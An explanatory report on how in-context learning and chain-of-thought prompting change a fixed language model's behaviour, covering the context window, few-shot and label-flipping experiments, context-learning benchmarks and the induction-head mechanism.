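# In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting: how language models change behaviour without retraining

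## Fixed weights, changing context

In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting change how a large language model behaves without changing the model itself. A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and companies then use the trained model in chatbots, coding tools and other products. Training usually stops at that point. The same model can still sort complaints by a scheme invented after its training ended, or solve a sum it got wrong a minute earlier because the user has now asked it to show its working. Only the text given to the model differs between such cases.

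### How a model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then processes these numbers using its weights, which are numbers set during training. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After training, the weights stay fixed. In this report, θ stands for all the weights together.

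As text passes through the network, each layer computes temporary values, called activations, for every token. GPT-3 has 96 layers and represents each token with 12,288 numbers at each layer. Activations depend on both the weights and the text. They last only until processing ends, though a provider may keep copies for a while to avoid recomputing them.

Most language models are transformers, in which each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then mixes information from those tokens into the current one in proportion to the scores. The second, a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's activations separately. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, so an example at the top of a prompt (the text sent to the model) can affect an answer at the bottom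 only through attention. The weights fix the rule for computing the scores, but the scores themselves depend on the text, so a network with fixed weights can treat the same question differently when the surrounding text changes.

The last layer gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole network again on the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words therefore takes several hundred passes through the same weights.

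The context is all the text a model can read when it produces its next token: instructions, examples, documents, conversation and its own earlier output. Its maximum length is the context window. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's page for a 2026 model, lists 1 million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, GPT-3's window held roughly five pages and the 2026 model's holds 2,500.

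Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", as opposed to the much larger body of text used in training. A chat application typically fills this memory by sending the conversation so far with each new message, along with material of its own. The context starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and which the user usually does not see. In Anthropic's illustration of a session with Claude Code, its programming tool, the context contains 4,200 tokens of system prompt, 680 tokens of notes from earlier sessions and 280 tokens about the user's computer before the user types anything. Together, these are more than twice what GPT-3's context window could hold.

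### Writing the change down

A short formula keeps these ingredients apart:

p(y | x, c; θ)

It stands for the probability that the model produces output y, given a query x and a context c, with weights θ. Since the model writes one token at a time, this probability is a product over the tokens of the output:

p(y | x, c; θ) = p(y₁ | x, c; θ) × p(y₂ | x, c, y₁; θ) × p(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂; θ) × …

Strictly speaking, the context also includes the query x and any part of y the model has already written. Writing x separately lets us hold the question fixed and vary everything around it.

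A behaviour change without retraining is then a difference that the context causes between p(y | x, no context; θ) and p(y | x, c; θ), with x and θ held fixed. Few products run with an empty context, so in practice the comparison is mostly between one context and another.

In-context learning and chain-of-thought prompting are both ways of producing such a difference. The term "in-context learning" comes from the 2020 GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues specified tasks purely through text, using an instruction or a few demonstrations (worked input and output pairs), without updating the weights. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced "chain-of-thought prompting" for prompts whose demonstrations include intermediate reasoning. The term now also covers plain instructions to reason.

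In a question from Wei and colleagues, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has now. Given only the question, a model may reply with a number straight away or continue in some other way, because nothing in the text settles what kind of reply should follow. If three demonstrations come first, each a different word problem followed by "The answer is" and a number, replies of that form become much more probable, but the model still has to reach the number without writing out any steps. If an instruction to reason step by step replaces the demonstrations, the most probable opening is a line of working, such as 23 − 20 = 3. Once written, that line is part of the context, and the model only has to add 3 and 6.

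Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, compared prompts on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, using a descendant of GPT-3. The model got 17.7% right when given only the question, 33.7% with two demonstrations, 33.8% with eight, and 78.7% when the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". With this last prompt, they ran the model twice on each problem. The first run produced the reasoning. They then added that reasoning and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the prompt, and the model completed the sentence.

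Even the bare condition needed some phrase to cue a number. Changing that phrase to the simpler "The answer is" raised the score from 17.7% to 22.7%, though a reader would take the two phrases to mean the same thing. The model is weak by present standards and the problems are easy, but the figures are useful here because the weights were identical in every condition.

Developers later trained models to write a long chain of thought without being asked, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward). These are called reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how another was trained. For each question, the trainers sampled 16 answers and rewarded correct final results and the required layout, but did not score the content of the reasoning. During training, the replies grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens,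 and accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That improvement is a change in θ, so the weights now hold a general tendency to reason at length. Each time someone uses the model afterwards, it writes a particular chain of thought into the context, which then influences the answer without changing the weights.

### Which changes count

The definition looks tidy, but several everyday events seem to sit on its edge.

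| Case | What differs | A change through context? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The draw, from the same distribution | No |
| The provider silently replaces the model | θ, along with the model version | No |
| Retrieved documents | c | Yes |
| Saved memories | c, refilled from storage | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | θ | No |
| The system updates its weights in use | c, and then θ because of c | Only the part that does not pass through θ |

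Sampling is more complicated than the table shows. Software normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two replies to the same prompt can differ even though p is the same. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Even then, replies from commercial services can still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round, that order affects the last digits of the sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference can change which one the software picks, and the texts diverge from there.

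tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) reports the size of the effect in the company's test: 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different replies, with the first split at around the 103rd token. After engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 came out the same. In the unrepaired case the computed probabilities really did differ slightly while x, c and θ stayed the same, which is why the definition has to require that the context bring the difference about.

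It also follows that a single reply under each context proves little, so testers have to compare how often each kind of reply occurs. For some models this is the only option, because the temperature cannot be lowered. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the page on that model for Amazon's cloud customers, says the temperature must be set to 1.0 or left unset. It also says users cannot switch off the model's reasoning, so testers cannot get an answer without a chain of thought for comparison.

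If a chatbot's manner changes overnight, the provider may have edited the system prompt, which is a change in c, or swapped the model, which is a change in θ. Both look the same to the user. Swaps are frequent. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed within six months. Developers who call a model directly are better able to tell which changed, because they can request a version by name, such as claude-fable-5-2, the identifier given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

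Even so, a single product can use more than one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, separate safety classifiers can decline a request to that model, and developers can have the request retried on another Claude model. Anthropic documents this openly, but a person using a developer's app could still get replies from two models in one conversation and attribute the difference to something they had typed.

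In retrieval, a search system finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The passages affect the model's output distribution only while they are in the prompt. *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (Mei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 1,400 papers, calls context "the primary mechanism" for steering models' behaviour. Saved memories work the same way. They outlast the conversation because they are stored in a file, and software loads them back into the context.

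Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. Brown and colleagues say it typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, but the number doesn't determine whether something is fine-tuning. Training on just ten examples changes θ, whereas putting the same ten in a prompt changes only c. The resulting behaviour may look similar for a while, but clearing the context, including any saved notes, and asking again will show the difference. The prompt will no longer have an effect, while the effect of fine-tuning will remain for everyone who uses those weights.

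The hardest case is a system that updates its weights while in use. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe current language models as "largely static" after deployment and compare them to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. Their experimental architecture, Hope, modifies parts of itself as it processes text. In such a system the context changes θ, so a formula with a single fixed θ no longer describes the system. The text's immediate effect still counts as a change through context, but any effect that persists in the altered weights does not.

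Behrouz and colleagues would probably not draw the line so firmly. They treat training itself as in-context learning, with the whole training corpus as the context. They also see learning as a range of update speeds, with attention at one extreme and the MLP weights of a deployed transformer, which never update, at the other. Those may be better terms for describing systems like Hope. For a standard transformer in use today, the line between c and θ stays sharp because the weights are fixed.

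### Whether anything changes at all

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the model's behaviour has not changed. The model is a function that takes in text and returns probabilities, so different input gives different output, just as a calculator shows 5 for 2 + 3 and 7 for 2 + 5.

The sceptic is right that the function is fixed. But unlike someone using a calculator, who types in the whole input, a chatbot user supplies only x, because the operator has already set c. The user is therefore working with a function of x alone, and that function changes when c does. Two people can put the same question to the same weights, get incompatible answers, and have no way of seeing why.

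There is a mathematical result that makes the sceptic's position less comfortable. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that running a transformer block (attention followed by an MLP) with a context gives the same result as running it without the context but with slightly different MLP weights. If W stands for those weights and T for the block's output, then

T(c, x; W) = T(x; W + ΔW(c))

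where the adjustment ΔW depends on the context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and again finds an adjustment of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix other than no change at all.

The equation relates two ways of calculating the same output. No stored weight changes, and each new context needs its own ΔW. Because the outputs are equal, anyone who calls the right-hand side a change in the model's behaviour should say the same of the left-hand side. "Nothing has changed" is the correct answer if someone asks whether the weight file on the provider's servers is the one that was tested, but predicting how the model will respond to a given question also requires knowing c.

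## What in-context learning is and how far it goes

The term "in-context learning" covers at least three abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

A company that wants a model to sort customer emails could put a few in the prompt, each marked "complaint" or "praise". The model met that distinction many times in training, so the demonstrations mainly show it which familiar job to do and what an answer should look like. Researchers call this task recognition. If the company instead marks the emails "K" and "R" under a private scheme, the model has to work out from the demonstrations what each letter stands for. This is called task learning. The company could also paste in a returns policy that its lawyers finished last week and ask whether a certain customer is due a refund. The prompt may then contain no demonstrations, and the model has to learn new facts and rules from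 the document and reason with them. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built a benchmark for this ability, call it context learning.

### Few-shot prompting

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 its tasks in three ways: with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one demonstration (one-shot), or with as many demonstrations as the window would hold, usually between 10 and 100 (few-shot). Some of their results, in percent correct:

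| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscrambling a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These gains probably have several causes. GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers most of the time, and a single example removed nearly all the errors, which suggests that the example helped the model identify the task. The answers to trivia questions must come from the weights, since demonstrations about other questions don't contain them. On LAMBADA, one demonstration reduced performance, while a larger number improved it considerably. Brown and colleagues attributed the improvement to format, because several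 examples allowed the model to infer that the blank took exactly one word.

Removing stray characters is a better candidate for a task that GPT-3 learned from the demonstrations. The model has to recover a word that has punctuation and spaces scattered between its letters. Few people have deliberately written out that exercise, and demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy from 8% to 67%. Demonstrations did not help it with reversed words, though, so it could not learn every small puzzle this way.

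On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.0 after fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 89.0. On one component test, deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell from such scores whether few-shot prompting taught a model a task from scratch or only helped it identify one it had learned in training. They wrote that the balance probably varied by task. Translation, for instance, has to come from training, because nobody can teach a model French with a few dozen sentence pairs.

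### Telling recognition from learning

One way to separate the two is to tamper with the labels. Suppose the prompt contains these film reviews, each with the wrong label:

- "A dull film with a lazy script": positive
- "I laughed the whole way through": negative
- "Two hours I will never get back": positive
- "Beautifully acted and very moving": negative

Suppose the demonstrations reverse the sentiment labels and the query is "The best thing I have seen all year". A model that answers "positive" has recognised a sentiment task but used the labels in their ordinary sense, despite the demonstrations. A model that answers "negative" may have picked up the reversed mapping, or it may have repeated the label of the last demonstration. To distinguish between these, a tester has to run many queries and shuffle the examples.

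The table shows the expected accuracy over many such queries. An answer is correct if it fits the ordinary meaning, except with the made-up labels, where it must fit the demonstrations.

| Labels in the demonstrations | If the model only recognises the task | If it relies only on the pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | High |
| Random | High | About 50% |
| Flipped | High | Near 0% |
| Made-up, such as "foo" and "bar" | About 50% | High |

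The usual test, which uses correct labels, can't distinguish the columns. An accuracy of around 50% with flipped labels is also ambiguous, because the model may be wavering between the two readings or may have lost track of the task.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and tested 12 models, including GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of only 2.6 percentage points in classification tasks and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Removing the demonstrations reduced it far more. The researchers found that the demonstrations helped by showing the available labels, the kind of input text to expect and the format. For those models and tasks, most of the benefit of few-shot prompting seemed to come from helping the model recognise the task.

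Models tested with random labels may still be able to learn a mapping. Random labels contain no rule to learn, and in a two-way task about half of them are right by chance. A model that can follow a new rule might fall back on the labels' ordinary meanings when the examples show no consistent alternative.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations they gave to several families of models. The small models hardly reacted. The large ones followed the demonstrations, and the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. A score that far below 50% means that the model was giving the reversed answer most of the time. Large models also did better than small ones with made-up labels. Further training to follow instructions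 improved performance with made-up labels but made models less likely to follow flipped ones, so it seems to have also strengthened their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used a similar method in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* and found similar results. Performance from recognition alone was respectable even in small models and did not grow much with model size or more demonstrations, while performance from learning the mapping grew with both.

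Even the 22.5% figure shows less than it may seem to, because a model that gives reversed answers had already learned to tell praise from blame in training. The few demonstration reviews taught it only to swap two words.

### Copying an example or combining the rules

Demonstrations can also produce a correct answer by a shortcut, if the query closely resembles one of them and the model reuses its answer. Ordinary tests rarely reveal this, because copying and applying the rule often give the same output. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which they give different ones. One of their prompts runs roughly as follows:

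- small dap = dap-il
- big trum = trum-or
- one fen = fen-um
- many pab = pab-nak
- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
- big one zud = zud-or-um
- big many wug = ?

"Big" adds "-or" and "many" adds "-nak", so the answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the ending from the nearest worked example containing "big" will instead write "wug-or-um". The words and endings change with every prompt, so training on particular endings does not help.

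If p_r is the probability that the model gives to the correct form and p_c the probability it gives to the copied one, then

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three were in between. Size does not explain the split. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, combined the endings. The models that preferred the right form could usually also write it unaided. When the researchers removed the misleading example, the models favoured the copied answer less, but removing unrelated lines had little effect.

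Yang and colleagues used published snapshots of some open models from different points in training to see when the ability appeared. Between 336 billion and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" in the question began to influence OLMo-2-7B's answer more than the nearest example did. The model did not beat chance at picking the right form from four options until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could not write the form itself until about 3.6 trillion. It could reproduce each ending separately long before that. Several other training runs followed the same order, but in 11 of the 16 series of snapshots that the researchers examined, the model never became reliable at the task.

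Further training could supply the missing skill only if it exercised that skill. Another billion tokens of ordinary text containing definitions did not help a small model, but synthetic documents that defined endings and then required the model to produce them did. A separate set of exercises, built from real documents, made models better at classification tasks with made-up or swapped labels but did not change their performance on the endings. So "good at in-context learning" is probably too coarse to describe any model, because following a relabelling and combining two definitions can improve separately.

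### A language from a grammar book

The prompts described so far contain only a few lines of text, but larger context windows made it possible to supply a whole body of knowledge. An early test used Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea and almost no presence on the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave models extracts from a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. They scored the models' translations with chrF, which measures character overlap with a reference translation on a scale up to 100. The best models scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

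Those models could read only parts of the book at a time. In 2024 Google put the entire grammar, the word list and the sentences into the much longer context window of Gemini 1.5. It reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Many people took this as a striking case of a machine reading a grammar and then using the language.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book was responsible for the improvement in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They put the book's grammatical explanations and its many translated example sentences in separate prompts. Almost all the improvement came from the translated examples. They found much the same for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the sentence pairs did about as well as the large model with the book.

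The context did enable the model to translate. But the model was mostly generalising from pairs of sentences, as in large-scale few-shot prompting, so the Kalamang results provide little evidence of whether it can read a stated rule and apply it. Grammatical information helped more with tasks about grammar, such as judging whether a sentence is well formed.

### Invented laws and rule systems

CL-bench tests the use of stated rules much more directly. Dou and colleagues, at Tencent and Fudan University, released it in February 2026. It has 500 contexts, 1,899 tasks and 31,607 yes-or-no criteria for marking the answers. Experts in each field wrote all of it, spending an average of about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Contexts average about 10,000 tokens and can run to 65,000.

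Experts designed the tasks to make answers from memory useless. Some invented material, such as the legal system of a fictional country, with precedents, or a programming language with its own syntax. Others altered real material by changing a historical event or a mathematical definition, or used recent or very specialised writing that models were unlikely to have learned. The tasks include deciding a case under the invented legal system, playing a new game by its rules, carrying out a procedure from a manual and finding the law behind a set of measurements. About half of the tasks build on the answers to earlier ones in the same conversation.

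In one example, the context is the documentation for a fictional drone delivery system. A user asks the model to arrange an urgent shipment of hazardous material in gusting wind and to skip the safety checks by calling a function that does not exist. The operator's instructions require the model to refuse anything unsafe and offer an alternative built from documented functions. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call the nonexistent function, but its alternative left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria, so it failed the task.

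GPT-5.1 did best of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of tasks, against an average of 17.2%. When the researchers withheld the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved under 1%; *ContextGuard* (2026) gives the figure as 0.9%, on a sample of 1,000 tasks. The question and the weights are the same in both conditions, so the context accounts for almost everything the model got right. This is considerably better evidence than the Kalamang case that models can take up new rules from text.

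The scores varied a lot with the kind of material. GPT-5.1 solved over 40% of the tasks on legal and regulatory texts, where the main job is to find the right provision and apply it. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. Models did worst on tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, solving about 11% on average. More reasoning helped a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at its low setting to 23.7% at its high one.

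### Why the scores are low

CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual criteria and solved 22.55% of the tasks in the same run. If the failures were independent, it would have solved only about 1% of the tasks (0.76^16.6). The failures evidently cluster, with some answers meeting every criterion and others missing several.

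Strict marking also magnifies mistakes by the marker, which is itself a language model. Dou and colleagues report that the marker agreed with human annotators, and with two other models, more than 90% of the time. But even a marker that wrongly rejected one satisfied criterion in a hundred would fail about 15% of perfect answers. The true solve rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the published ones, although wrongly accepting unmet criteria would offset this.

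Zhong and colleagues report that models mostly miss local rules about how an answer must be given. In one task, a model reads a 40,000-token manual and then logs anomalies in a stream of events. The manual requires a particular warning flag when an event number is missing, so a model that notices the gap but describes it in its own words still fails. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single criterion, and in about three quarters of them the missed criterion was a rule of this kind. Users seldom hint at these requirements in their questions, but 95.5% of the requirements can be traced to something in the context.

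The researchers then had the model list the local requirements before answering, write a draft, check it against the list and repair it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.55% to 28.14%, and Gemini 3 Pro and a smaller Qwen model improved by similar amounts. A general critique of the same length brought no gain, and a list taken from a different task made the results worse than no list, so the extra computation does not explain the improvement. The gain was still modest. The lists covered 94.4% of the relevant requirements, so in most of the tasks that still failed, the model had probably listed the rule but not followed it, or got the substance wrong.

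### How far the scores have moved

| Date (2026) | Model | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | – |
| April | GPT-5.4 | – | 19.3% |
| July | GPT-5.1, listing the rules first | 28.1% | – |
| September | Kimi K3 | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| September | Hy4-preview | 27.6% | 21.5% |

The September figures come from *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026). The best score for a model working without special help rose by about four points in seven months, to 27.6%. That is slow compared with many benchmarks, but the September comparison includes none of the leading closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so 27.6% is best read as a lower bound on what current models can do. Newer models also do not always score higher, as GPT-5.2 solved 18.1% in the original test and its predecessor solved 23.7%.

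The AllSpark Team also showed that training can directly improve this ability. They took 3,515 public documents, including court opinions, technical standards and company filings, and had a model change the names and numbers, renumber the sections and shuffle the lists. They generated questions about the altered versions and had a strong model answer each one twice, with and without the document. A question went into the training set only if the model met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the gap was at least 40 percentage points.

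A Qwen model with 35 billion weights improved from 13.7% to 22.8% on CL-bench after training on about 10,000 such examples, and to 24.6% after a round of reinforcement learning, level with a model of 2.4 trillion weights. Some of the gain may be specific to the test, since the team chose documents to match CL-bench's categories and used its marking prompt to set the reward. But the model also improved on separate tests of long documents and of following instructions, while its score for recalling facts fell slightly. Since 10,000 examples can reduce the long-context weakness this much, it is probably due in part to the tasks models were trained on.

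*CL-bench Life* (2026), by the same groups at Tencent and Fudan, uses material from everyday life instead of manuals and statutes. Its 405 tasks draw on group chats, scattered notes, revision histories, browsing records and fitness logs. In one task, the model must read a book club's long chat about planning a dinner and identify the organiser and the date and venue the members finally chose. In another, it must compare workout logs from before and after an injury to determine which muscle groups were most affected. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%.

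These tasks are hard in a different way, because a chat log has no clause stating the rule. The model has to infer that a later message cancelled an earlier one, or that two nicknames belong to the same person. Mixing up participants was a common cause of failure in group chats. Solve rates were not strongly related to input length, whereas in CL-bench itself they fell as inputs grew, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between the shortest and longest.

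### What happens as the context grows

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested the effect of length by giving models the same 15 kinds of office task with increasing amounts of material to search. In one task, the model acts as an agent, using software tools to search a course website and an inbox for final exam details and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the material grows from about 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 96.0% of runs at the smallest size, 65.3% at 64,000 tokens, 34.0% at 128,000 and 14.7% at 256,000. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72.0% at the smallest size to 21.3% at the largest.

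Claude's last drop happened partly because its context window held 200,000 tokens, so the largest version did not fit and the software cut off the oldest text. GPT-5.2's performance also declined, even though its window had room to spare. The models stopped applying constraints from the instructions and altered details as they copied them. Beyond about 96,000 tokens of material, the number of searches also levelled off although there was more to find, and information the models never retrieved couldn't affect their answers.

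A longer version of a LOCA-bench task can also involve more work, with more courses to check and more exceptions to handle, so the decline is not purely an effect of length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) comes closer to separating the two effects by keeping the length at about 128,000 tokens and changing the task. Models search a long list of words for a short run that meets some condition. Finding a run in alphabetical order, which requires comparing neighbouring words, was harder than finding one whose words each contained certain letters. Most models also did much worse when asked for all the qualifying runs instead of any one of them, even though only one existed and the right answer was the same. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception and did better. A model that accepts a million tokens can therefore be reliable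 for only some questions about them.

Irrelevant text in a prompt can itself lower a model's accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a November 2026 account of a new model, describes a test of factual questions with four demonstrations in the prompt. Adding documents that did not contain the answer lowered the model's scores by 30–40% compared with the same questions without them, even though the paper reports good progress on standard long-context benchmarks. Training on questions with irrelevant documents attached reduced the drop to 10%. A retrieval system that adds a poor search result to the prompt can therefore get worse answers than if it had added nothing.

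### The same facts in context and in the weights

A company that wants a model to use its returns policy could paste the policy into every prompt or fine-tune the model on it. Fine-tuning saves space in the prompt, but a model generalises differently from text it was fine-tuned on than from text in its prompt.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", for example that a made-up person composed a made-up piece. The models could name the piece when asked about the person, but did no better than chance when asked who composed the piece. The same gap appeared with real facts from ordinary training. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. Models had little trouble with either direction when the statement was in the prompt.

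Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more systematic in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote sets of facts with nonsense words, so that earlier training could not help, and gave the same facts to a Gemini model either in its context or through fine-tuning. In a typical item, the model is given the fact that femps are more dangerous than glons and is then tested on whether glons are less dangerous than femps. Other items require it to combine two statements. The model generally drew these inferences better from context than from fine-tuning, and the difference was very large on simple reversals.

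A plausible reason is that fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each training sentence more likely, before anyone knows what the question will be. When the facts are in context, the model processes them together with the question and can relate them in whatever way the question requires. Lampinen and colleagues had a model reason about the facts in context, added its inferences to the training text and fine-tuned on both. Consistent with this explanation, this closed much of the gap and sometimes did better than context alone.

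Fine-tuning did better than context on some of their tests, and it could handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of knowledge. The tests also used small sets of facts that fitted well within the context window, a much easier setting than LOCA-bench at 256,000 tokens. A short policy that changes often is probably better kept in the prompt. The choice is less clear for a large, stable body of material, because the model would have to reread all of it for each question.

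### When the context contradicts training

Some CL-bench contexts conflict with what models learned in training, because the experts deliberately altered real definitions and events. A model may then read the new rule but still answer by the old one. Such memories can be strong. When the AllSpark Team checked its rewritten documents, a model that could answer questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly from memory scored almost zero on the rewritten version, because the names it remembered were now wrong.

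Whether the context or the memory prevails depends partly on how much evidence the prompt contains. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on Gemini 1.5 Pro with far longer prompts. With few demonstrations, the ordinary meanings of the labels interfered, but with hundreds the model learned the reversed labels almost as well as the normal ones.

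Whether a model accepts a wrong answer from a document also depends on how plausible that answer is. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, altering the answers in the accompanying documents by different amounts. Models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the altered figure was far from the correct one, and more often when they had been less confident in their original answer. A doubled drug dose may therefore be more dangerous than one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, because the model is more likely to accept it.

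None of this settles what a model ought to do. If the document is this week's price list, the model should drop the price it remembers. If it is a mistaken web page, the model should not. CL-bench rewards only deference to the context, because there the context is right by construction. *When Context Misleads* (2026) sets out a test with the opposite requirement, called FakeContext-Bench. Its demonstrations consistently follow some false rule, and the query then asks for the real-world answer. A prompt of this kind might give every animal one leg too many and then ask how many legs a spider really has. The main score is

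Reality Rate = N_R / (N_R + N_C)

where N_R counts the answers that fit reality and N_C those that fit the demonstrations. A model that says nine has learned the rule perfectly well and applied it to a question that the rule does not cover. No fixed degree of trust in the context would do well on both benchmarks. The model has to work out from the wording of the request which source should govern the answer, and users often leave that unsaid.

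## How a fixed network adapts to its prompt

Researchers have four main accounts of how a network picks up a task from its prompt. In the first, particular attention components find earlier text and copy what came after it. In the second, the network runs a small learning algorithm as it processes the prompt. In the third, the network uses the prompt as evidence about which familiar task is under way. In the fourth, the prompt has the same effect as a temporary change to the weights. Each account has good evidence, but most of that evidence comes from small networks or simple problems.

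### Finding a match and copying what followed

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights for scoring earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the two heads make the model more likely to predict B next.

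Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached the word "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the process has two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies information about each token into the activations of the token after it. The activations at "Dursley" now record that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In a later layer, the "induction head" compares the current token, "Mrs", with these records. It finds the match at "Dursley", gives that position a high score and copies the token forward, which raises the probability that the next word is "Dursley".

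The induction head needs the earlier step to find "Dursley", because the word itself does not resemble "Mrs". A standard transformer therefore needs at least two layers to carry out both steps.

The rule works for any A and B, so it can continue sequences that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated strings of random tokens. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once induction heads had formed, models predicted the later syllables of "Dursleys" much better and the first "Potter" worse.

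Literal copying cannot sort customer emails, since each email is different. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some attention heads in larger models match similar text, not just identical text. If a new email resembles an earlier one marked "complaint", such a head would copy "complaint". This would explain much of few-shot prompting.

Their main evidence comes from observing 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This advantage jumped between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same window in which induction heads formed. Before the jump, the correct token received less than 1.2 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, and afterwards it received about 1.5 times as much. One-layer models showed neither change, but they did improve when the researchers altered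 the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token directly. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning.

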